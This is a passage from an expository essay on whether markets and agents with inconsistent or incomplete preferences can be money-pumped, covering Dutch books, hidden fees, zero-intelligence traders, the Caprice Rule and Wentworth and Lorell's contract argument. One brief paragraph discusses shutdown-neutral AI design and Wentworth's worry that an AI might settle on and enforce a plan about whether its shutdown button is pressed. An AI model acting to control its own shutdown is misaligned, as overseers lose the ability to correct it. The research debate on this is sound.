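The competition that protects a Naif can come from other Naifs. Suppose everyone in the market is a Naif with the same endowment, and food trades one-for-one across days. Each wants to eat 3 units on day 1, which is exactly what each has, and plans to swap half a unit of day-2 food for day-3 food when day 2 comes. They couldn't all make this swap, because nobody would be selling day-3 food, but when day 2 comes none of them will want to make it. Supply therefore equals demand on both days without any trade. Each Naif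 turns down the arbitrageur's day-1 offer of 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 because he expects to get 3, 1.5 and 1.5 at market prices, even though he will never make the day-2 swap this requires.

### What the theorem assumes

Laibson and Yariv (2007) established the general result in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the conditions in detail. Consumers must know present and future prices, and those prices must stay fixed. Their preferences must also be time-separable, meaning that on any given day the utility of a plan is a sum of separate terms, one for each day's consumption. Each term must be continuous and strictly increasing, with each extra unit of consumption adding less than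 the last.

If a consumer's preferences are separable, she never has a reason to throw food away. She can always eat spare food today, which raises her utility today and has no effect on what she will want tomorrow.

Laibson and Yariv's own counterexample, which Selden and Wei report, drops this assumption. On day 1, the consumer cares only about c₃. On day 2, her utility is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1, so what she ate on day 1 affects what she wants. Let α be ½ and let food trade one for one. She has a quarter of a unit for day 1 and half a unit for day 3, and she correctly foresees how she will behave on day 2:

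- If she eats the quarter on day 1, she will swap all her day-3 food for day-2 food.
- If she saves the quarter, she will have 0.75 units on day 2 and will leave only 0.25 for day 3.
- If she throws the quarter away, she will leave all 0.5 units for day 3.

So she throws it away. Unlike Naif, who loses food because he doesn't foresee his own behaviour, this consumer loses food because she foresees hers, and competition among sellers doesn't help her.

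When preferences aren't separable, there may be no equilibrium. *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences* (Gabrieli and Ghosal, 2009) constructs an economy of identical people who correctly foresee their own behaviour. Over some range, the more wealth they carry into day 2, the less they leave for day 3. They would not choose to hold exactly what they own at any prices, even negative ones.

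Gabrieli and Ghosal also report that an economy of identical naive consumers has no equilibrium in which they foresee prices correctly. Their proof requires the plans people make on day 1, as well as their actual purchases, to add up to the available supply, so it doesn't contradict the market of Naifs above. If the Naifs' plans had to add up in this way, day-3 food would cost 2 units of day-2 food on day 1, and the price would fall to 1 on day 2. An outsider who foresaw this could sell the Naifs day-3 food for almost 2 units and buy it back for a little over 1. Consumers who mispredict their own choices can therefore be safe from exploitation, but only if they predict prices correctly.

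Trading costs also weaken the protection. Yariv and Laibson (2004) found in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, that with trading costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose each trade costs Naif 0.01 units of that day's food. If he arranges his swap on day 1 and reverses it on day 2, he ends up with 2.99, 1.99 and 1. A consumer with the same preferences who knew she would reverse the swap wouldn't pay for it. Naif's loss is a Dutch book, but he loses only the two fees, whereas the lone arbitrageur took about 0.33 units.

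At market prices and without trading costs, Naif's consumption gives no sign that he is inconsistent. By Selden and Wei's formula, he eats exactly what a consistent consumer would eat if she maximised

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

She would spend half her wealth on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3, so she would consume 3, 2 and 1. But the lone arbitrageur could not exploit her. The same consumption can therefore come from someone who is vulnerable to a money pump or someone who is not. Yariv and Laibson showed that a standard model can explain almost any pattern of demand in a market of inconsistent consumers, but it may predict badly when the market changes.

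### When every self loses

Protection from Dutch books is a weak guarantee. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. The total is again 6, so at one-for-one prices he first trades for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This is not a Dutch book, because he eats more on day 1 than he would have without trading. But he likes the result less than his endowment on each of the three days:

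| Utility judged on | Endowment (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Outcome (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

Foresight doesn't solve the problem, because a consumer who knows she will want more food on day 2 still ends up with 3, 2 and 1. If she makes no trade on day 1, she will swap some day-3 food for day-2 food on day 2 and end with 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17. By her day-1 preferences, that is worth only 1.417. Since she will trade away some day-3 food anyway, she prefers to eat more on day 1.

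She could do better if someone sold her a contract that bound her to a plan. According to Laibson, this works only if she knows she needs the contract, it covers everything that might happen, and no third party helps her out of it later. A contract she can't undo is also risky if she is likely to make mistakes.

The economist Robert Sugden argues for judging markets by the opportunities they offer and not by preferences that may be incoherent. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), he shows that when everyone trades at the same market-clearing prices, no group of traders will all want a set of exchanges that they could carry out between themselves but that the market doesn't allow. In any such set, whatever one person receives another gives up, so the net costs at market prices add up to zero. If the market rules out one person's part because it costs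 more than she can pay, someone else must be giving up more than he receives, valued at market prices. He could get the same goods on the market and have money left over, so he has no reason to join in.

*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extends the approach to several periods, in response to people who want governments to correct consumers' choices. By this standard the market has served Naif well, because each day he could buy anything he could afford, but Laibson's example shows that this can be worth very little to him.

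### Prices that buyers don't see

The theorem assumes that consumers know the prices, but sellers can hide them. Laibson describes a model that he and Xavier Gabaix published in 2006, in which banks compete for customers who may not notice extra charges. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, and the bank charges $60 in fees that half its customers don't expect. The other half avoid the fees, but this takes effort worth $10. The fees bring in $30 per customer on average, so competition drives the advertised price down to $70, where the banks make no profit. Customers who don't expect the fees pay $130 in total for an account that costs $100 to run, while the others pay $70 and put in $10 worth of effort.

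Here competition removes the banks' profit but leaves the unwary customers' loss, which pays for the careful customers' discount. An honest rival can't fix this by advertising. Suppose it explains the fees to everybody and offers an account at $100 with no extras. A customer who now understands the fees can stay with his current bank and avoid them, at a total cost of $80, so he has no reason to switch. Laibson calls this the curse of education, because teaching customers about the fees makes them unprofitable without winning their business.

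He gives the example of a printer that cost $29.99 but would need about $2,400 of ink to print 500 pages a month for four years. In one survey, only 3% of buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought their printer. In a study of 76 iPod auctions, raising the shipping charge by $1 raised the seller's total revenue by $1.13 when the charge was hidden until checkout, and by $0.66 when it was at the top of the page.

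Simple confusion among buyers can also keep prices above cost. If buyers misjudge the value of each seller's product by a random amount that follows a bell curve, the gap between price and cost shrinks very slowly as sellers enter. With a hundred sellers, the gap is 61% of what it is with ten, and with a million it is 32%. Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes competitive prices, which a large number of sellers doesn't guarantee.

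### Equilibrium without a ranking

Naif has a complete ranking on any given day, but Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1974 that a market can have equilibrium prices even if traders' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. He and David Gale gave another version of the result in 1975. Won and Yannelis (2008), in *Equilibrium theory with unbounded consumption sets and non-ordered preferences*, extend the result to markets in which traders can owe unlimited amounts.

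These theorems replace each trader's utility function with a list P(x) for every basket x, containing all the baskets that the trader strictly prefers to x. In a competitive equilibrium, no trader can afford anything on the list for the basket they hold. This condition doesn't require the lists for different baskets to form a ranking.

A trader with circular preferences may always see something better. The job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, so if he can choose any of the three, he is never content. Convexity ensures that he has a choice he can settle on. Won and Yannelis require that no basket be a mixture of baskets that the trader strictly prefers to it. Suppose the candidate can divide his time between the contracts. To compare two divisions, he imagines drawing one contract at random from each, in proportion to the time spent on it, and prefers the division more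 likely to yield the contract he likes better. His preferences over A, B and C are still circular, but if he spends a third of his time on each, no other division is better, because any contract drawn from another division is as likely to be worse than the one drawn from his as it is to be better.

The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose that for every basket x the trader can afford, he can also afford one he prefers. If his preferences are continuous and meet the convexity condition, we can choose for each x a mixture f(x) of affordable baskets he prefers to x, so that f(x) varies continuously with x. By a fixed-point theorem, f(x) = x for some x. That basket would be a mixture of baskets preferred to itself, which contradicts the convexity condition. So at any prices that limit him to a bounded set of baskets, he can find one that he won't want to exchange for any other he can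 afford. A larger fixed-point argument shows that there are prices at which all the traders' choices can be met at once. Nau and McCardle's theorem on arbitrage also relies on convexity.

Won and Yannelis's example doesn't establish their further claim that money pumps never work in equilibrium. They describe a trader with intransitive and incomplete preferences, and three baskets that supposedly form a pump. But every swap this trader strictly prefers gives him more of the second good, so such swaps can never bring him back to his starting basket, as a money pump requires.

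The argument from prices better supports a narrower claim, that a trader who trades in a circle loses nothing if everyone trades at the same fixed prices. He gets full value for each basket he gives up, so he ends with what he had at the start. To profit from the candidate, the dean must be able to charge a fee on each swap, and the candidate must be unable to make the swap for less elsewhere. Neither condition would hold in a competitive market. But if every seller has to charge something to cover costs, a candidate who can only hold whole contracts will keep paying it.

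### Random bidders

To test how much sense traders need to reach a good allocation, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder imposed one rule, which they called a budget constraint, that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. With this rule, the auctions achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. LiCalzi and colleagues note that human subjects do about as well in the laboratory.

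A simplified example shows the rule's effect. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 6. Buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, name random prices between 0 and 14, and trade if the bid is at least the asking price. This continues until no more trades are possible. Without the rule, both sellers always eventually sell, and the total gain is (10 + 6) − (4 + 8) = 4, or 67% of the maximum.

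With the rule, each buyer bids at random between 0 and his value, and each seller asks at random between her cost and 14. When the first buyer meets the first seller, they trade 18% of the time. The first buyer and second seller trade in 3.3% of their meetings, as do the second buyer and first seller, and the second buyer and second seller can never trade. The first buyer and first seller, who are the best match, therefore trade first about 73% of the time, and the average gain is 91% of the maximum. The traders with the most to gain accept the widest range of prices, so they tend to trade with each other even though they bid and ask at random.

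Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from its traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Critics reply that the budget constraint builds in the rationality that the trading programs are supposed to lack. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* shows that this constraint is a constraint of individual rationality. A buyer refuses to pay 8 for something worth 6 to him because he would be worse off, not because he lacks the money. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* makes the similar objection that the programs don't maximise utility, but every trade they make improves it.

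The critics are right about the rule against trading at a loss, which is the same veto that protects Alice and Bob. A program that bids at random but follows this rule misses many gains, but it can't be exploited as long as its values and costs stay fixed. Naif also refuses every trade he thinks will hurt him, but his standard changes overnight, so he needs competing sellers as well as the veto to protect him.

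Thirty years after the original experiment, Sunder (2023) stated the conclusion more cautiously in *The importance of structural rationality*. In simulations with simple artificial traders, some important market outcomes are robust, while others depend on how intelligent the traders are.

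## Whether incomplete preferences lose out over a series of offers

Naif loses food to a lone arbitrageur because his preferences change overnight. The owner of the Fabergé egg has preferences that are stable and contain no cycles, but she can't rank the egg against the wedding album. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how she responds to offers to swap items she can't rank, which her preferences alone don't determine.

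A is the egg, A+ is the egg plus a dollar, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. She ranks A+ above A and A above A−, but can't rank the album, B, against any of them. She starts with A and faces one of two decision trees. Unless stated otherwise, she knows both offers in advance.

In the loss test, the second swap costs her a dollar:

1. Keep A and stop, or swap it for B.
2. If she now has B, keep it, or swap it for A−.

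In the gain test, the second swap brings her a dollar:

1. Keep A and stop, or swap it for B.
2. If she now has B, keep it, or swap it for A+.

Ending with A− fails the loss test, because she could have kept A. Ending with A fails the gain test, because she could have had A+. Ending with B fails neither, since she doesn't rank it below anything else she could have had.

Suppose she is willing to choose any option she doesn't rank below the alternative. This rule fails both tests. She may swap A for B and then B for A−, which loses her a dollar. If she tosses a coin whenever she can't rank the two options, this happens a quarter of the time, and the outsider can try again. In the gain test, she keeps A half the time and misses A+.

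Wentworth's rule in *Why Subagents?* is to keep what you have unless the offer is strictly better. An agent who follows this rule never makes the first swap, so she passes the loss test but always fails the gain test.

### Keeping what you have

Behavioural economists usually explain status quo maintenance, the habit of keeping what one already has, by letting a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, so nobody can judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. He suggests instead that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete.

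In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues that people take a sensible precaution against harm when they keep what they have until someone offers them something unambiguously better. He attributes several supposed anomalies to this habit, including the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

Her choices may look circular. She keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A+, and swaps A for A+. An observer who took every choice for a preference would conclude that she prefers A to B, B to A+ and A+ to A. But nobody can charge her for going round the circle, because she never swaps between the egg and the album. However, Mandler's defence is about avoiding harm, and the dollar she misses out on in the gain test is not a harm in his sense.

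### The Caprice Rule

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes a different policy, which he later named the Caprice Rule. An agent following it never chooses an option she ranks below one she turned down earlier. In the loss test, she may swap A for B, but she will then refuse A− because she ranks it below A, which she gave up.

Thornley proves that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can take X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. If she ranked both Y and Z below X, she would take X. So if she waits, at least one of them, say Z, is not below X. If Y is below X, the rule requires her to choose Z. That would go against her preferences only if she ranked Z below Y, but then, by transitivity, Z would also be below X, which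 contradicts the assumption that it is not.

If she can always keep what she holds, she needs even less to avoid losses, because memory is enough. Suppose she has so far turned down nothing better than what she has now. If the next offer is better than what she has, she can take it, because it can't be worse than anything she turned down. If it isn't better, she can keep what she has.

The gain test does require foresight. If she doesn't know that A+ is coming, she may well keep A. If she does know, keeping A means turning down A+ for something worse. So she swaps A for B, and then either keeps B or takes A+.

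| Rule | Loss test | Gain test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose anything not ranked lower | May end with A−: fails | May end with A: fails |
| Keep what you have unless the offer is strictly better | Ends with A: passes | Ends with A: fails |
| Caprice Rule, with foresight | Ends with A or B: passes | Ends with B or A+: passes |

### Petersen's theorem

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a version of the look-ahead rule works in every tree, however large, and not just in the two small ones. He calls a chooser unexploitable if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss. This standard is weaker than inexploitability, and even the coin-tosser meets it, since nothing compels her to take A−. He calls a chooser opportunistic if her preferences, together with her rule, never permit her to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

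Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the chooser considers the plans still open to her at each point and discards any she ranks below another. She also discards any she considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the rest, she may pick any plan that she didn't rank below another acceptable plan at an earlier point. At the second step of the loss test, she discards neither B nor A−, but she ranked A− below A at the start, so she may pick only B.

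The theorem doesn't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. An agent who meets this condition and knows the whole decision tree can reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start and no others, so she is opportunistic.

Petersen also allows for uncertainty about what will happen, and there the conditions depend on how she plans:

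- A naive chooser sets out on a plan she likes and may choose a new one at every step. The result holds for her if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.
- A sophisticated chooser works backwards from her own later choices. She doesn't need that condition, but she does need the part of the rule that looks back at earlier rankings. Without it, Petersen shows, she may fail to be opportunistic.
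- A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, so she never carries out one that was inferior from the outset.

When preferences between outcomes have gaps, an appealing rule for comparing uncertain plans can create a cycle, even if the original preferences contain none. The rule ranks one plan above another if it could turn out better and could never turn out worse. Say a gamble pays A+ on heads and B−, the album with a dollar's charge, on tails. The rule ranks the gamble above the egg, A, because A+ is better than A and B− isn't worse. It also ranks the album, B, above the gamble, because B is better than B− and isn't worse than A+. Swapping the roles of egg and album gives a second gamble that ranks above B and below A, which completes the cycle.

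Petersen avoids this by representing the chooser with a set of utility functions. One plan counts as better than another only if all the functions agree. Some of them assign far less utility to the album than to the egg, so they rank the gamble below A. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) addresses the related question of when she must prefer one gamble to another.

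An agent with incomplete preferences can still lose out when she gets an offer she didn't foresee. She might keep A and then learn that swapping it for B would have led to A+, which she prefers to A. But someone with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so Petersen attributes the loss to the unforeseen offer, not to the incomplete preferences.

### Four offers for an egg

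Gustafsson nevertheless argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rationality requires complete preferences. He grants that the loss test is a poor way to make money, because she may keep the album after the first swap, and the outsider will then have only exchanged one treasure for another. But he thinks that if she makes both swaps, the first must have been a mistake. By the second swap she no longer has A, and she gives up only the album, which she doesn't prefer to A−. He concludes that she should never swap A for B when A− might follow, whatever she expects to do later.

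He then turns her caution against her. Suppose the outsider announces the following offers, which end as soon as she accepts one, and suppose a few dollars never settle the choice between egg and album:

1. Keep the egg, but pay $1.
2. If you refuse that, keep the egg, but pay $2.
3. If you refuse that too, take the album for free.
4. If you still refuse, take the album and pay $1. Otherwise you keep the egg for free.

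At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she risks paying $1 for an album she could have had for free, and she can't get anything she prefers to the free album. She would therefore accept the third. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she risks paying $2 instead of $1, and she can't get anything she prefers to what she would have had by accepting. So she pays $1, although refusing all four offers would have left her with the egg for free.

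But someone who follows Wentworth's rule refuses all four offers and keeps the egg. Someone who follows the Caprice Rule ends with the egg or the album and pays nothing, because she won't pay for an album she has just refused for free. Gustafsson's chooser loses her dollar because she can't count on herself to refuse the fourth offer.

What if she is certain that she would refuse it? Gustafsson replies that his argument for caution makes no assumptions about what she expects. It would fail if breaking her own rule later were irrational, but he denies that it would be. He assumes that only the options still open to her should guide a choice, a principle called decision-tree separability. The free album she refused is, on this view, a sunk cost. (*Choices without preferences*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*, is kinder to sunk costs. *Choices without preferences* (2025) counts the sunk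 cost effect among the apparent anomalies that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences can illuminate.)

Separability allows her to accept the fourth offer but doesn't require it. She can refuse it every time without acting against any preference, and then the outsider gets nothing. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but an outsider can only make money from someone who accepts. Thornley likewise distinguishes what rationality requires from what capable agents will do. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that Gustafsson's case against circular preferences ignores both memory and foresight. The objection about foresight doesn't apply to his stronger pumps, in which the victim reasons backwards from the last offer.

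Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness, so they also depend on how this dispute is resolved. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite both Thornley and Petersen in arguing that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

### Does the Caprice Rule fill in the gaps?

The rule goes some way toward giving her a complete ranking. Once she has given up A for B, she refuses A− every time, as if she preferred B to it. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A as well. If the rule protected her only by gradually completing her ranking, it would be a roundabout way of acquiring a utility function.

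However, she never has to rank A+ against B. Petersen considers options that fall into classes, where she can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. He proves that however many unforeseen offers she receives, her choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. Here there are two classes, one with the three versions of the egg and one with only the album, so her choice stays arbitrary among at least two options. If the unforeseen offers only give her new chances to choose among the old options, the rule adds no rankings to those she already had.

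In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule merely moves the whole process to the beginning. She picks one of the acceptable plans and then behaves as though she had complete preferences that fit it. Petersen answers that if she chooses from A, A+ and B on two occasions, she may take B the first time and A+ the second, so she doesn't strictly prefer B. She isn't indifferent either, since the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between egg and album.

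The disagreement is partly due to different aims for preference gaps. Thornley hopes to use them to design AI systems that don't try to control whether anyone switches them off. Wentworth fears that such a system would settle on a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button, or one in which no one does, and then enforce that plan. Petersen agrees that leaving both plans open isn't enough, and points to further requirements in Thornley's proposal.

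Petersen has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether avoiding losses requires a trader to have a utility function. Some utility function may describe everything she does after choosing a plan, but it won't predict what she would do if she started again. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who may name a first price almost at random and then keep later prices consistent with it. They call this coherent arbitrariness, which *Choices without preferences* also tries to explain.

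Petersen's bound doesn't apply to markets. It requires that an agent who can rank X against Y and Y against Z can also rank X against Z. A market can't meet this condition if its traders disagree about which of two allocations is better. It can't rank those two against each other, but it can rank both above a third in which everyone has next to nothing, because all the traders agree that the third is worse.

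### What separate traders can do

A group can have the same gaps as the egg's owner. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

If David and John could each approve a swap without the other's consent, they would behave like the chooser who picks freely. David could swap pepperoni for anchovy, and John could then swap anchovy for mushroom, leaving both worse off than with pepperoni. Giving each a veto prevents this and makes the pair follow Wentworth's rule. In *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study a closely related standard for individuals and groups. It requires only that a choice be at least as good as some reference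 option, such as the status quo.

Now suppose the pair start with mushroom, and an outsider offers anchovy and then pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy, so they fail the gain test. A single chooser with the same gaps who followed the Caprice Rule would accept the anchovy, because she would be content to end with either anchovy or pepperoni. John would not be content to end with anchovy, so he would agree to it only if he could count on David to accept pepperoni next. But David would prefer to keep the anchovy. The pair can therefore be left with mushroom even if they both foresee the entire series of offers.

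Side payments can solve this. Suppose each point of utility is worth one coin to either of them. In the first swap, John loses 1 point and David gains 2, so David pays John 1.5 coins to accept it. In the second, David loses 1 point and John gains 2, so John pays David 1.5 coins. The payments cancel out, and each is one point better off than with mushroom. Neither had to know that the second offer was coming. The pair's preferences also no longer have a gap, because with side payments they rank the pizzas by total value, at 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni.

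They need foresight again if the first swap lowers the total. Suppose John loathes anchovy, so the first swap costs him 3 coins and gains David only 2. David's gain is too small to compensate John, so they would accept the swap only if both expected the pepperoni offer. John would also want to agree beforehand on the price of David's consent to the pepperoni, since David could otherwise demand most of the gain. If they have no coins at all, David has to promise in advance not to veto the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell rely on contracts of this kind, though they admit that the traders in their model look ahead only when they sign a contract, not when they trade.

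This helps explain a disagreement in Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The character who speaks for Wentworth thinks that few real systems take every certain gain, while his opponent expects traders to do so if they are competent enough. John and David can't take every certain gain through competence alone, because they also need to be able to pay each other or make binding promises.

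Payments are harder to arrange when the traders are undecided. John might demand 3 coins to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, but pay at most half a coin to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. David would then refuse to pay John to accept the first swap, and John would refuse to pay David to accept the second. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* adds that someone who sticks with the status quo may not consider it better than the alternatives, so her choices reveal little about how much compensation she would need.

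## Whether traders would contract their way to a common utility function

In Wentworth's example of a market that passes up a certain gain, Alice and Bob each vetoed one of two offers that together would have given Alice 2 peppers and left Bob no worse off. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers. Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

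Soares expects traders who can't pay each other to try hard to find a way. If they can't, he thinks they can still do well by agreeing in advance. Suppose exactly one of two offers will come, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. If each vetoes any offer that costs them a dollar, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

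In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell build on this idea to argue that traders whose vetoes leave gaps in the group's preferences can sign a contract that benefits each of them on average, and that a group with no such contract left to sign has a utility function.

### A contract about pizza toppings

John and David share a plain cheese pizza, which is worth 0 to both. As before, John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. They receive two offers, one after the other, to replace their current pizza. Each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza.

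They always accept the first offer, because both prefer anything to cheese. If the first offer was mushroom, they will swap it only for pepperoni, since John vetoes anchovy. If it was pepperoni or anchovy, they keep it whatever they are offered next.

Suppose they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each promise changes the outcome for one of the nine equally likely pairs of offers. Mushroom followed by anchovy now ends in anchovy, and anchovy followed by pepperoni ends in pepperoni.

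| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 |

Anchovy is as likely as before, but 1/9 of probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. The pair also now have a complete ranking, which from best to worst is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

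### Tossing a coin for a veto

The two promises don't always balance. If the second offer is pepperoni half the time, and mushroom and anchovy a quarter of the time each, David has to give way twice as often as John. David gains 2 points with probability 1/12 and loses 1 point with probability 2/12, so his expected gain from the contract is zero, while John's is 1/4 of a point.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. When John and David sign, they toss a coin to decide whether David's promise binds him, while John's promise always binds. Compared with vetoes, the probability of anchovy stays at 1/3, mushroom falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and pepperoni rises from 1/2 to 7/12, so John and David each gain 1/12 of a point on average.

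Other odds would also work. If David's promise binds him with probability q, he gains (1 − q)/6 and John gains q/3 − 1/12, so neither loses as long as q is between 1/4 and 1. Only one contract in this range keeps anchovy equally likely, but John would prefer a higher q and David a lower one.

Even when all three toppings are equally likely every time, a third offer gives David more chances to lose his anchovy, so his promise should bind him with probability 2/3. The chance of mushroom falls from 4/27 to 1/27, the chance of pepperoni rises from 14/27 to 17/27, and each trader again gains 1/9 of a point.

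The general argument starts with a group that prefers B to A but doesn't rank a third option, C, against either. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The contract makes the group willing to swap A for C with probability p, and C for B with probability q. Raising p makes C a more frequent result, and raising q makes it a less frequent one. Set both to 1 and compare the frequency of C with what it was before the contract:

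- If C is now more frequent, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 the group gives up C without ever gaining it, so C is less frequent than it was originally. The frequency changes continuously, so at some p in between it equals the original.
- If C is now less frequent, keep p at 1 and lower q instead.

Either way, C is as likely as before, and some probability has moved from A to B. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a swap may also affect which later swaps the group makes. They expect the argument to still hold if each option's value accounts for the later swaps it makes possible.

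### Groups with nothing left to sign

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when there are options A, B and C with B preferred to A and C unranked against both, as with the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album. If a group's preferences are strongly incomplete, it has a reason to sign another contract. Otherwise, it has a utility function, at least when there are finitely many options and its preferences are transitive.

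To see why, suppose the group doesn't rank x against y, or y against z. Then it can't rank x against z either, because if it did, the three would form such a trio. So "no preference" is transitive, and we can sort the options into classes, with no preferences within a class and a preference between any two options from different classes.

If the group prefers an option in one class to an option in another, it must prefer every option in the first class to every option in the second. For example, if it prefers y to x, and x′ is in the same class as x, it must also prefer y to x′. Otherwise it would prefer x′ to y and y to x, and so x′ to x, although they are in the same class. We can therefore number the classes from least to most preferred, and each option's utility is the number of its class.

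The coin toss for David's veto is an example. If his promise doesn't bind him, the pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni or anchovy, but won't swap those two for each other. Their preferences are still incomplete, but no longer strongly incomplete. Cheese gets a utility of 0, mushroom 1, and pepperoni and anchovy 2 each. Wentworth and Lorell count the pair as maximising utility, on the grounds that even an indifferent chooser may want a small incentive before swapping.

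That treatment depends on which pizzas are available. If there is also a slightly better pepperoni pizza, which both prefer to the ordinary one, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to the better pepperoni too, the pair's preferences are strongly incomplete again and they have a reason to sign another contract. The argument also yields only a ranking of pizzas. To maximise *expected* utility, a group must also rank gambles consistently, which requires further assumptions.

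### Traders who look ahead

John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia", but reply that it may be realistic when something else, such as a designer, evolution or AI training, sets the preferences in advance. Alternatively, the traders could always look ahead, each valuing a pizza partly for what they might later exchange it for.

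Foresight can remove the need for the contract, as in the earlier case with two offers and all three toppings equally likely. If both traders look ahead, they know that if they still have the cheese at the last offer, they will accept any topping, which is worth 2 on average to each. David therefore vetoes mushroom as a first offer, because if they accepted it, John would then veto anchovy and David could expect only 4/3. John vetoes anchovy as a first offer, because they would be stuck with it and he would get 1. Pepperoni would give John 3 and David 2, which is what David expects from keeping the cheese, so he is indifferent between accepting and vetoing it.

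If David lets the pepperoni through, John can expect 7/3 and David 2. John would now refuse the original contract, which gives him only 20/9. No other contract could help one of them without hurting the other, because their vetoes already maximize the average of twice John's utility plus David's. Pepperoni scores 8 on that measure and the other two toppings score 5 each, and the pair end up with pepperoni whenever anyone offers it. But if David vetoes the pepperoni as well, each can expect only 2, and the original contract would help both.

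When traders look ahead, the value of a pizza also changes with time and news. If some vegetarians are trading sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is valuable even to people who dislike it, but less so as the evening goes on or the vegetarians leave. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the contract should commit the traders to a policy for responding to news rather than to a fixed ranking of toppings. Any common utility function would then apply to pizzas at particular times, given what the traders expect.

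Thornley thinks the argument fails as a claim about single agents because of the problem of foresight. An agent who sees the offers coming can avoid the loss by following his Caprice Rule, without completing her preferences. If she doesn't see them coming, she never learns that she missed anything, so the loss gives her no reason to change. He grants that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent who doesn't, but the traditional coherence argument was that advanced agents would do this for themselves.

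Wentworth answers that real agents usually look ahead but don't know which offers they will get. Thornley would have such an agent treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose she can keep the egg or swap it for the album, and if she swaps, there is an even chance that someone will then offer her the egg and a dollar for the album. Thornley argues that if she has no preference between the egg and this gamble, she makes no mistake by keeping the egg. One can object that she should take the gamble because it might turn out better and could never turn out worse, but choosing by that rule makes preferences with gaps circular.

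The dilemma is weaker when applied to markets. Foresight alone doesn't always keep John and David from ending up with mushroom, so they have a reason to sign a contract. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences may not have that reason.

### Different forecasts and one-way swaps

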